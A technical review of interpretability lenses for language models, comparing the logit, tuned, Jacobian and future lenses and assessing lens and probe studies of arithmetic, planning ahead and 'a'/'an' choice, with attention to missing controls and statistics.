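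Correlations between positions can also make a trained lens misleading. Suppose a late layer copies a value $y$ from an earlier position into the final state, and some coordinate $x$ of the current state happens to equal $y$ throughout the training text. A trained lens can then predict the output perfectly from $x$. But changing $x$ would not change the output, so the derivative with respect to $x$ is zero and the Jacobian lens gives $x$ no weight.

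The two approaches agree if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and nothing else affects the output, because the average derivative then equals the slope of the best linear fit, by Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this result to relate the Jacobian lens to the best possible linear readout, and works out the errors that arise when states aren't Gaussian or layers aren't linear. Real transformers violate both of the lemma's conditions, and the example with $x$ and $y$ violates the second.

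### Anthropic's comparison of the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, including multi-step questions, rhymes, typing errors and order of operations. Each prompt requires a known intermediate word that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position and counted the word as found if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They then summarised the results over many values of $k$.

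The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a new line.

The test favours the Jacobian lens in some respects, because every intermediate is a single token and a lens gets no credit for predicting the output well. The result supports the claim that the Jacobian lens is better at showing that an unspoken step is in the state. It is much weaker evidence of the layer at which the step first appears, because the score counts a word as found at any layer.

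They also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the model's states. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swapping one intermediate word for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the other two lenses largely useless for interventions. That seems too strong, since removing their directions had about half the effect of removing the Jacobian lens's.

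The order reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poor prediction a feature, because they want to see the computation and not the output. For the first digit of 402, however, the next token is what we want to read, so the tuned lens's objective fits better, even though it tends to guess early.

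Nanda found the comparison persuasive. Gurnee and colleagues describe their results as fairly consistent across versions of the Jacobian lens, but Nanda points out that the version for the present output alone only mildly outperforms the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from including later outputs. He adds that Gurnee and colleagues do find this version better in earlier layers when they inspect the readings by eye, and that their scores may not capture this.

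If Nanda is right, the lens benefits less from correcting the coordinates than from widening the set of outputs. For arithmetic, its main advantage would then depend on the same averaging that removes information about a digit's place.

### Noise in early layers and missing words

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings, and their top tokens almost never agreed. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the others there, but when Gurnee and colleagues removed its constant $b_l$, its readings became almost identical to the logit lens's. Its advantage in these layers came entirely from $b_l$, which is the same for every prompt and so reflects which tokens are common, not anything about the state.

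From about layer 38 to layer 58, the Jacobian lens began to show intermediate steps that the logit lens mostly missed. Between layers 62 and 92, the logit lens began to show them too. In the last few layers, all three lenses gave the model's next token.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know why the early readings are poor. The early layers may not yet hold anything the model could output as words, or they may hold it in a form that an average derivative across so many layers cannot recover. The researchers could not make sense of some readings even in the middle layers.

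Averaging can also hide a direction that has a strong effect, because a change to the state may raise a token's score in some contexts and lower it in others, so that the effects cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes this with three quantities: the size of an effect, its consistency across contexts, and its consistency across time lags. It compares the theory's predictions with lenses computed for a small transformer and for a Bayes filter, a standard procedure for tracking a hidden state. A direction that encodes a digit only during additions could also fade in the average, since additions are rare in ordinary text.

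Tuned and Jacobian lenses are still restricted to single tokens. Nanda notes that a model that reaches 22 as an intermediate result probably has a direction for 22, even if its tokeniser splits numbers into digits and the Jacobian lens therefore has no vector for it.

The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", which leaves the reader to guess the connection. Similarly, a reading that contained the digits 4, 0 and 2 wouldn't show how they fit together.

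As a partial remedy, they built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete, and averaged the model's states at the end of those passages. They then corrected this average for the model's overall average state and for correlations between coordinates, and used the result as the word's direction. On 126 multi-step questions, the template lens found intermediates at about the same rate whether they were one, two, three or four tokens long, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer in early layers. It also relies on correlation, as the tuned lens does, because it is built from contexts in which the model is about to output the word.

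### Replications and a failed one

Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses and to produce many false positives. Other researchers can easily repeat such tests because the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses on its page *jacobian lens*. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used some of these for Qwen and Llama models and computed its own for Gemma. Its code matched Anthropic's to within $10^{-8}$ on a shared model, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation of the readings.

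*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on Minerva-7B, a smaller model, by counting answers that the model appeared to hold but did not give. With the same positions and thresholds, the Jacobian lens found more of them at every depth:

| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

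The result is in the same direction as Anthropic's, but the margin is only two to four prompts. The study's intervention tests use 25 prompts, 18 of which have the same kind of framing.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found the opposite. Its author, a self-described beginner, used 60 prompts to check how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Checks on the code showed that it reproduced the logit lens exactly when $J_l$ was the identity and that its derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes. Increasing the data from 30 to 150 sequences barely changed the result.

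Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the post didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps. It found that leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but not enough to make it the best lens. On Claude, excluding the first few tokens made no meaningful difference, so settings that work for a large model may not suit a small one.

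The post also shows that common tokens can rank highly for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Both lenses add a constant to the scores, and this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. When the author subtracted it, the correct token's typical rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A study of sums should therefore compare the correct digit with other digits, which are similarly common, rather than with the whole vocabulary.

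The post's other test is harder to dismiss. It measured how well each lens, applied at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, predicted the tokens one to five positions further ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats, which corresponds to a probability thousands of times smaller. This lens averages over outputs at up to 127 later positions, without singling out the next five. A lens built this way may still show that a word will matter later, but predicting the token at a particular distance requires a method fitted to that distance.

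## How the future lens predicts later tokens from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) fitted such methods to GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Their main example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". They take a single hidden state at "in" and try to recover all three tokens from it, numbering them N=0 ("New"), N=1 ("York") and N=2 ("City").

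### Four ways to read the state

Let $T$ be the position of "in" and $h_T^l$ the hidden state there after layer $l$. Let $p_{T+N}$ be the model's own distribution for the token at distance $N$. At "in", the model computes $p_T$, in which "New" is the most likely token. It computes $p_{T+1}$, in which "York" is the most likely token, only once "New" is in the text. All four methods estimate $p_{T+N}$ from $h_T^l$.

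The simplest is a linear map $g_N$ from the state to a score for every token:

$$\hat p_{T+N} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(g_N(h_T^l)\right)$$

GPT-J's states have 4,096 coordinates and its output has 50,400 scores, so one such map needs about 206 million weights.

Another linear map, $f_N$, extends the idea of the tuned lens to later positions. It estimates the final-layer state at position $T+N$ and leaves the decoding to the model's own output head:

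$$\hat h_{T+N}^{L} = f_N(h_T^l), \qquad \hat p_{T+N} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(\hat h_{T+N}^{L})\right)$$

This takes about 17 million weights. Both kinds of map need separate training for each layer and each distance.

The third method needs no training, because GPT-J itself does the reading. Pal and colleagues run the model on a generic prompt $c$, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replace the state at its last position, $M$, with $h_T^l$. Then they let the remaining layers run. If $G(c)$ is the model's output distribution for prompt $c$, the reading is

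$$\hat p_M = G\left(c \;\|\; h_M^l := h_T^l\right)$$

This is activation patching between two unrelated prompts. Nothing in the generic prompt suggests New York, so if the model now writes "New", the transplanted state must have caused it.

To read "York", they append the real "New" to the generic prompt. To read "City", they append "New York". In general, the model receives all the output tokens before the one it has to predict:

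$$\hat p_{M+N} = G\left(c, x_{T+1}, \dots, x_{T+N} \;\|\; h_M^l := h_T^l\right)$$

A fixed prompt may fail to bring out information that the state contains. The fourth method therefore replaces the words of the prompt with ten trained vectors, which need not match the embedding of any word. With the model frozen, training adjusts the vectors to minimise the KL divergence between $\hat p_{M+N}$ and $p_{T+N}$. Each layer gets its own prompt. Prompts trained for N=1 worked best and also did well at other distances, while prompts trained for other distances did poorly at N=1.

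### Results on GPT-J

Pal and colleagues took all their text from the Pile, the corpus used to train GPT-J. They trained the linear maps on 100,000 tokens and the prompts on 10,000 of those, then tested on another 1,000. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched GPT-J's own top token at that distance, even if the original text had a different token. They kept only places where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. These are probably easier than average, so accuracy would probably be lower on unfiltered text.

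The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent at its best layer.

| Method | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to a final-layer state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

A bigram model predicts each token from the one before it, here using counts from 900,000 documents. At N=1, it was right 20.1% of the time. The trained prompt more than doubled that accuracy, and the sampling error with 1,000 test tokens is only about ±3 percentage points. The fixed prompt did no better than the bigram model, but its wrong guesses were more plausible than those of the linear maps. Under GPT-J, the fixed prompt's top tokens had an average surprisal (negative log probability) of 8.8, compared with 14.1 and 15.3 for the two maps.

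Accuracy also depended heavily on how confident GPT-J was in its next token. At N=1, the trained prompt was right 26% of the time when that confidence was below 30%, 57% when it was between 30% and 60%, 77% when it was between 60% and 90%, and 95% when it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest trusting the readings when the model is confident. That is reasonable practical advice, but models are often confident in the middle of a long word or a set phrase, where the following tokens are also easy to guess.

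Pal and colleagues also built a display that shows four predicted tokens for every layer and position, and the method is named after it. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the early layers at "from" give places such as Australia and Boston as the next token. They see the first association with a film at around layer 6. At layer 17, the display shows a wrong first token followed by "Back to the", and at layer 25 it shows the full "Back to the Future".

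*Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023) concludes on its project page that by the time the model reaches "from", it "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future". The display there supports a weaker claim. Only one of the 28 layers gives the film's whole title in order, and the next two give "Back movie" and "the movie". The middle layers clearly contain information about the film, but this could be the topic rather than the four tokens in sequence.

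### The effect of the supplied tokens

As the distance grows from N=1 to N=3, the linear maps get worse and the fixed prompt gets better. This is probably because the linear maps use only the state at "in", whereas the prompt methods also receive one more real token at each step. By N=3 the model has received three tokens of the answer and could often predict the fourth without any transplanted state.

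The comparison between the trained prompt and the linear maps is uneven because, at N=1, the trained prompt predicts "York" from the state and the word "New", while the linear maps use the state alone. That extra word may account for some of the 19-point gap between 48.4% and 29.2%. A fairer test would give the trained prompt the same "New" but a state from an unrelated text, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The bigram baseline can only partly replace this test, because GPT-J is much better at continuing text than a table of word pairs.

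The last layer provides a rough version of this control. A state transplanted at layer 28 can change the prediction of "New" but not of "York", because later positions can read the state only through attention in higher layers, and there are none. The "Marty McFly" display is consistent with this. At layer 28, the state at "Mc" gives the correct "Fly" followed by a full stop and blank lines, and the state at "from" gives "Back" followed by "future" and a full stop.

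The trained prompt predicts later tokens best from middle-layer states, with accuracy peaking at layer 14. A late state has few layers left through which to influence later positions, so accuracy would fall towards the end even if the state still held information about those tokens. This complicates Pal and colleagues' interpretation of the peak as a sign that the middle layers encode the later tokens. The peak marks the layer whose states this method reads best, and a different method could peak elsewhere.

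### Numerals

Pal and colleagues break down the N=1 results at layer 14 by the type of token whose hidden state they read. When that token was a numeral, the trained prompt was right 33.3% of the time, the fixed prompt 20.8%, the map to a final-layer state 16.7% and the map to the vocabulary 12.5%.

Numerals made up 2.4% of the test tokens, or about 24 of them, so the four percentages correspond to 8, 5, 4 and 3 correct predictions. A 95% confidence interval for 8 correct out of 24 is about 18% to 53%, so the trained prompt's result could easily have been near the overall 48% or below the bigram model's 20%.

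These figures are also weak evidence of how well the method predicts numbers. The hidden state came from a numeral, but the token two places later could be anything, such as the word after "1998,". The numerals that Pal and colleagues list as examples, "1998", "001" and "5", look like dates, codes and counts in ordinary text. They report no separate figures for sums, or even for cases where the predicted token was a digit.

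Pal and colleagues write that the trained prompt beats the linear maps for every type of token, but another row shows it scoring 23.3% on uppercase tokens without a leading space, while the linear maps scored 26.3% and 29.2%. This category also had about 24 tokens, and neither 23.3% nor 26.3% corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 24. The row may contain a misprint, which raises a question about the figures for small categories in general.

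### A plan or a familiar phrase

When the trained prompt recovers "York", the state at "in" may have encoded "York" as the token after next, or it may have encoded the city as a concept, which GPT-J then spelled out once it had "New". The state could also have held little more than the prediction "New", after which "York" is a common continuation. In that case, a linear map could also recover "York" by learning that states which predict "New" usually lead to "York".

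Two prompts with the same next token but different later tokens would distinguish the last possibility from the others. "Madison Square Garden is located in" and "The Superdome is located in" should both continue with "New", followed by "York" for the first and "Orleans" for the second. If the reading changes with the transplanted state while "New" stays fixed, the state contains more than the next token. This would still not show whether the state contains the word "York" or only the idea of the city.

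Pal and colleagues also tested whether their method works mainly inside long names. On named entities of several tokens, the best method scored 44%, 42% and 37% at N=1, 2 and 3, similar to or slightly below its overall results. Later tokens are therefore readable outside names too. However, many other phrases are just as familiar as names, and the test does not rule out that the method relies on those.

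GPT-J both produces the hidden state and decodes it, which makes errors hard to trace. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, discuss this problem for Patchscopes, a related framework that transplants a state into a prompt designed to make a model describe it. If the output makes no sense, the cause may be the original model, the model decoding the state, or the prompt. They suggest transplanting the state into several models to help find the cause.

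For "147 + 255 = 402", the lens is less likely to predict the second digit just by completing a familiar phrase, because a leading 4 does little to determine the next digit. But with any patch, the remaining layers could do the addition themselves, so predicting the 0 correctly would not show that the model had already computed it. A linear map is less able to add, so its success would be more informative, though it can still pick up regularities in its training sums. Tests on the later digits of sums therefore need their own controls.

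Pal and colleagues tested one model on mostly English text, at distances up to N=3. Others have since used the idea to generate text faster. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, fine-tuned ordinary models to predict several tokens at once and reported large speedups without a loss of quality. Since fine-tuning can teach a model to look further ahead, these speedups are weak evidence about what the original states contained. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) avoids that problem by proposing several tokens without additional training, and cites the future lens as a reason this should work.

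### Preparation or by-product

A language model is trained at each position to predict only the next token, so it isn't obvious why a hidden state should contain information about later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but is useful at later positions. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

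Pre-caching is possible because later positions attend to earlier states. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, the gradient that drives training is

$$\nabla_{\theta}\, \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward computation at position $i$ for reducing the loss at a later position. Wu and colleagues delete these terms in what they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but training never shapes those states to help later positions. The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching helps.

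They first built a task that should require it. Each position receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and the model has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n$$

The output at position $n$ never depends on $\sin(10\,x_n)$, but the outputs at the next ten positions might. With $p = 0.01$, there is a 90% chance that none of them does. Even so, two-layer transformers with ordinary training computed the sine at position $n$, and linear probes could read it from the first layer's state there. Their normalised loss at $p = 0.01$ was 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

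On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch in several ways and compared the cross-entropy loss:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that benefit, so breadcrumbs account for most of what this small model gains from earlier positions. The gap between myopic and ordinary models generally widened with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started from ordinary trained Pythia models and continued with myopic training, so part of the growing gap may reflect how much the switch disrupts a larger model.

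Their multiplication experiment is more relevant to arithmetic. They trained models of the same GPT-2 size on 10 million products, with one token per digit and the units digit first. Ordinary and myopic training both gave near-perfect accuracy when one number had at most three digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

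Padding five-digit operands with zeros to ten digits raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 99% but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. The zeros add no information about the product, so the ordinary model probably uses their positions for calculation. These small models only multiply, but they show that a transformer can learn to prepare for later digits when the calculation is too hard to finish at the point where it must output them.

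How far ahead a hidden state carries information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before an output carries about later tokens. In text generated from a formal grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens, while in path finding it also covered tokens much further ahead. Addition resembles path finding in that the correct first digit can depend on columns the model writes last.

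*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one position may also run at others where it is useless. A model might therefore compute a tens digit at "=" only because the same weights compute tens digits elsewhere, without any training pressure to prepare it there.

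They also repeated the myopic comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories and found a much larger gap, 3.29 against 2.53. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax did not depend on pre-caching. A token's position in the story did depend on it.

For Gemma 2, a much larger pretrained model, they could not repeat the training. Instead they removed one feature at a time from the state at position $i$ and measured $d_j$, the KL divergence this caused in the prediction of token $j$. Their features are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate components. The ratio

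$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high for features that mainly affect later tokens, which suggests pre-caching. They then trained a linear future lens for distances of up to five tokens and checked which features it relied on. Features with a high $Q$ contributed less than features with a low one. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

This result is a good reason not to treat a successful future lens as proof of planning. But it concerns what a linear map uses on average text, and a linear map may miss information that the model prepares in another form. Features with extreme values of $Q$ were unusually likely to involve code or other formal material, so arithmetic may rely on pre-caching more than the average suggests.

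### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A model writing English has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the next word, but the choice depends on that word's first sound. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used a future lens to test whether models predict the word before choosing the article. It studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to three billion parameters.

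The first step was to find a direction $d$ in the token embeddings that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. A linear classifier learned it from words such as "apple" and "banana", whose spelling matches their sound. Across the three models, the classifier correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", so it had learned more than the first letter.

Next they trained a linear future lens at the position just before the article:

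$$F_l(h_t^l) = W_l h_t^l + b_l$$

Training matched the decoded output to the model's actual distribution for the following word. Unlike in Pal and colleagues' method, $W_l$ had to be orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles and its transpose is its inverse. The test used 10,000 examples in which the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly. In late layers, that word was among the lens's top five tokens up to about 90% of the time. The lens did much worse when random words replaced the article. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its best score was 81.8% with the article and 45.1% with random words.

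They then used the lens in reverse to find a direction for the sound of the predicted word at the earlier position:

$$s_l = \frac{W_l^{\top} d}{\lVert W_l^{\top} d \rVert}$$

To test whether the model uses the state's component along $s_l$, the researchers set that component to its average for the other article and let the remaining layers run. At the best layer, this changed the model's choice of article in about 84 to 90% of cases in the three smaller models and 86.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Similar interventions changed 74.9% of choices between "le" or "la" and "l'" in French, and 66.3% of those between "un" and "uno" in Italian.

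This is stronger evidence than a future lens reading alone because it includes an intervention. Kim and Lee conclude that the model forecasts the word and uses its sound to choose the article, but the steering result has a simpler explanation. In the training examples, "an" always comes before a vowel sound, so the lens may learn to map a direction that only raises the score of "an" onto the direction for vowels. Running the lens in reverse would then recover the direction for "an", and steering along that direction would change the article without changing any forecast.

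This explanation fits the finding that steering worked only in the final layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, after the forecast had become readable. Comparing $s_l$ with the difference between the output head's rows for "an" and "a" would be a useful check. Kim and Lee note that the lens gives a limited account of the computation and does not identify its exact steps.

Even if their account is right, it does not describe pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense, because the model needs the sound of the later word to choose the next token. Similarly, after "147 + 255 =", a model that writes one digit per token needs the carry into the hundreds place to write 4 instead of 3, so training directly rewards it for encoding the carry in the state at "=". The model does not need the tens digit, 0, until one token later, and the state could contain the carry without containing that digit.

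## What lens readings show during arithmetic

The logit lens can follow a sum most directly when the whole answer is one token. Llama-3 writes three-digit sums this way. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) traced such sums through LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 32 layers that gets 99.7% of three-digit additions right.

### A sum in one token

The prompts have the form "Calculate: 147 + 255 = ", and Yan read the state at the space after the equals sign. For 1,000 random sums with three-digit operands and a three-digit answer, Yan recorded the first layer at which the correct token ranked top, which was always between layers 23 and 31. The paper's results section gives layer 30 as the most common, with 45.4% of the sums, but its analysis gives layer 28.

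Yan treats these readings as the last of four stages. The first three come from linear probes, with a separate probe for each layer.

| Stage | Test | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the formula | Probe: is the prompt a + b, b + a or a + a, where a is the larger number? | Nearly 100% by layer 14 on four-digit operands |
| Core calculation | Probes: which of ten neighbouring sums is correct, and does a given column carry? | Near 100% from about layer 19 |
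| Digits of the result | Probes: what are the hundreds, tens and units digits? | High and stable after layer 28 |
| Output | Logit lens: does the correct sum rank first? | First succeeds at layers 23 to 31 |

The name of the first stage is misleading. The problems 45 + 23 and 23 + 45 have the same layout, so the probe can distinguish them only by which operand is larger. Its success at layer 14 therefore shows that the state contains a comparison of the two numbers. The evidence is weaker for the third type, such as 66 + 66, which had only 72 training examples, compared with 5,000 for each of the others.

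This comparison also appears slightly early, given that Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found in patching experiments on Llama 3 8B that the operands reach the last position at layers 15 and 16. Both results can be true if the model compares the operands at an earlier position and passes the outcome on, or if it doesn't use the comparison to produce the answer. The layers may also differ a little between the two versions of the model. Yan's probe for the sum fits the patching results better, because its accuracy starts to climb at layer 8 but rises sharply only around layer 16.

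That probe tests only for the units digit of the sum, which is less than its name suggests. Yan grouped the sums into ranges such as 500–509 and 600–609, and within each range only the units digit changes. To pick 503 out of the ten candidates, the probe needs just the units digit, which depends only on the operands' units digits, not on any carry. The result at layer 19 is therefore good evidence that the state contains the units digit, but it provides no evidence about the tens digit, which is 0 in all of these sums.

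It also conflicts with the third stage, where probes for individual digits become stable only after layer 28 (layer 25 in the analysis). If the units digit is already readable at layer 19, the claim that digits emerge in a later stage can't be quite right. The digit probes may have stabilized late because they had too little training data. Each range of sums had 4,000 examples, but the digit probes had 1,000 problems in total, 800 for training, and a linear classifier on a state with thousands of coordinates needs many examples. The lens also ranks some complete answers first at layers 23 to 28, and a state that singles out the token 402 must already contain all three digits.

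Yan also applied the addition probe for the hundreds digit to other operations. In the results section, its accuracy peaks above 80% on multiplication and at 60–70% on subtraction. In the discussion section, however, Yan reports nearly 90% on both and says that subtraction did better. The probe clearly carries over to some extent, but we can't tell from the paper which operation it works better on.

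Yan infers from the lens readings that the decisive calculation happens in the last layers. The probe results are evidence against this for part of the sum, because probes can read the carries and the units digit by layer 19, at least four layers before the lens finds any answer. The lens also has a harder task, since it must rank one token above the rest of the vocabulary, while the probe for the sum chooses among ten candidates. Checking which of those ten tokens, 500 to 509, the lens scores highest at each layer would make the comparison fairer and would need no new training.

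No probe in the second stage tests the tens and hundreds digits, so the model could have the carries at layer 19 and still take several more layers to combine them with the raw sums. On Yan's evidence, the model completes the whole sum somewhere between layer 19 and the layer at which the lens shows it. Yan is more cautious on this point in the published abstract than in the body of the preprint. In the abstract, Yan says the results help explain why the logit lens is informative mainly in later layers, which attributes the late readings partly to the lens itself.

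Yan reports similar sequences for Mistral-7B-Instruct, though a problem with the dataset spoiled the sum experiment on that model. The lens test also differs there, since Yan tracks the first token of the result, which in Mistral is only the leading digit.

### Products inside longer expressions

The lens can't show a carry directly because a carry has no token of its own, but it can show the intermediate result of an expression with two operators. A model that evaluates "2 + 3 * 3 =" in the usual order should compute 9 before 11.

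*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* tested LLaMA 3.2-3B on 8,547 expressions of this kind, built from the digits 1 to 9, with and without parentheses. The study analysed only the 4,401 expressions the model answered correctly. The intermediate value appeared in the lens readings for 2,799 of these (63.6%), between layers 16 and 27 and most often at layers 18 and 19.

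The strength of this result depends on what counted as an appearance. The method section describes searching the top ten tokens for the value, but the results section reports that the value was the top token. The top-ten criterion is much easier to meet, especially for one-digit values.

Neither version rules out coincidence. In 2 + 1 * 3, the intermediate value 3 is also an operand, and the study doesn't mention excluding such prompts. A simple control would be to count how often the lens shows the value produced by the wrong order of operations, which is 5 for 2 + 3 * 3. If 5 appeared nearly as often as the correct intermediate value, 9, the readings would reflect small numbers in general rather than the product.

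Lens readings from the 4,146 prompts that the model got wrong would also have been useful. If the correct product appeared just as often in those readings, its appearance would have little to do with getting the answer right. For 1,602 of the correct answers, the lens showed no intermediate value. The model may have computed these answers in another way, or the lens may have missed a product that was there.

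At the layer where the value first appeared, the study also applied the output head after the attention block and again after the MLP. In every case, the value ranked first only after the MLP. This is consistent with the MLP doing the multiplication, but the MLP could equally have converted a product computed in an earlier layer into a form that the output head can decode.

To look for values that the lens misses, the study trained a linear probe to predict the intermediate result from the state at each layer. Its R² was high from just after layer 0, which, taken at face value, would mean the model has the product almost immediately.

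A linear probe can score well here without any product in the state. Take all 81 pairs of digits from 1 to 9. The best linear approximation to the product $xy$ is

$$xy \approx 5x + 5y - 25$$

which explains 88% of the variation in $xy$. For sums and differences, a linear formula is exact. Once attention has brought the operands into the state, a probe could therefore reach a high R² by weighting them itself, provided it can tell which two operands belong together. The probe would be more informative if it had to beat this formula, or if the study had tested it on the part of the product that the formula gets wrong.

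The study then switched off attention one layer at a time by setting the attention block's output to zero. This made 95.7% of the answers wrong at layer 0 and 42.2% wrong at layer 1. Removing attention after layer 19 had little effect. The lens showed the intermediate value less often when attention was removed at certain earlier layers, which are given as 5, 11 and 19 in the text but as 9, 13 and 19 in a caption.

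The error rate at layer 0 is weak evidence about arithmetic, because everything later in the network depends on that layer. The small effect after layer 19 suggests that by then the model has already moved most of the information it needs to the positions where it will use it. Lens readings of the intermediate value also peak at about that layer. However, other layers may still compensate for the loss of any single one.

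A second intervention tried to make the model add before multiplying in "3 + 4 * 5 =", which would give 35. The study swapped individual coordinates between the states at "+" and "*", ranked them by how much each swap raised the score of 35, and then swapped the highest-ranked ones together. This raised the wrong answer to first place in several cases, two of which the study shows, but it reports no success rate. Because the coordinates were selected for their effect on the token 35, some may simply promote that token and have nothing to do with the order of operations.

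The study's evidence that each operator's state encodes its place in the order of evaluation has a related weakness. A probe on the states after the first attention block identified with 100% accuracy whether an operator comes first or second. But the multiplication comes second in 2 * (3 + 4) and first in 2 * 3 + 4, and in both cases the model has processed only "2 *" when it reaches the multiplication sign. If the sign is a token of its own, its state is identical in both expressions, so no probe could label both correctly. The perfect accuracy suggests that the test set consisted of expressions in which earlier parentheses reveal the order.

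### Two and three steps with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives weight to tokens that a state makes more likely at any later point, so it might show a chain of intermediate values more clearly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* follows one such chain in Claude Opus 4.5. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model correctly answers 49. It should reach 21 and then 42 along the way.

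At the last token of the prompt, none of the three numbers appears in the readings through roughly the first third of the network. They then rise together and separate at about 71% of the depth. The number 21 reaches the top of the ranking first, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, so eight points is about two sampled layers.

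The order matches the calculation and is hard to explain by the final answer alone, since a lens that only predicted the output would show 49 throughout. According to the paper, activation patching points to the same depths. The joint rise in earlier layers is weaker evidence of calculation, because many numbers may become more likely once the model starts predicting a numerical answer. Plotting unrelated values such as 24, the sum of 17 and 7, would show how much of the rise is specific to the correct steps.

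The 21–42–49 sequence is one worked example, and an interactive display lets readers try other operands. The paper's larger comparison of lenses includes order-of-operations prompts, but the score doesn't depend on the order in which the values appear.

In the other example, the calculation is unrelated to the output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the readings begin with "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then show "nine" and then "seven". In the last layers they switch to "edly", the rest of the word.

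Gurnee and colleagues repeated this kind of test over many trials, with several phrasings of the instruction. A trial succeeded if the target value reached the top of the ranking at any layer and position. When told to think about the expression, models succeeded in a substantial fraction of trials, and larger models tended to do better. The success rate was about zero without that instruction. Telling models to ignore the expression produced a lower rate than telling them to think about it, but the rate was still above zero.

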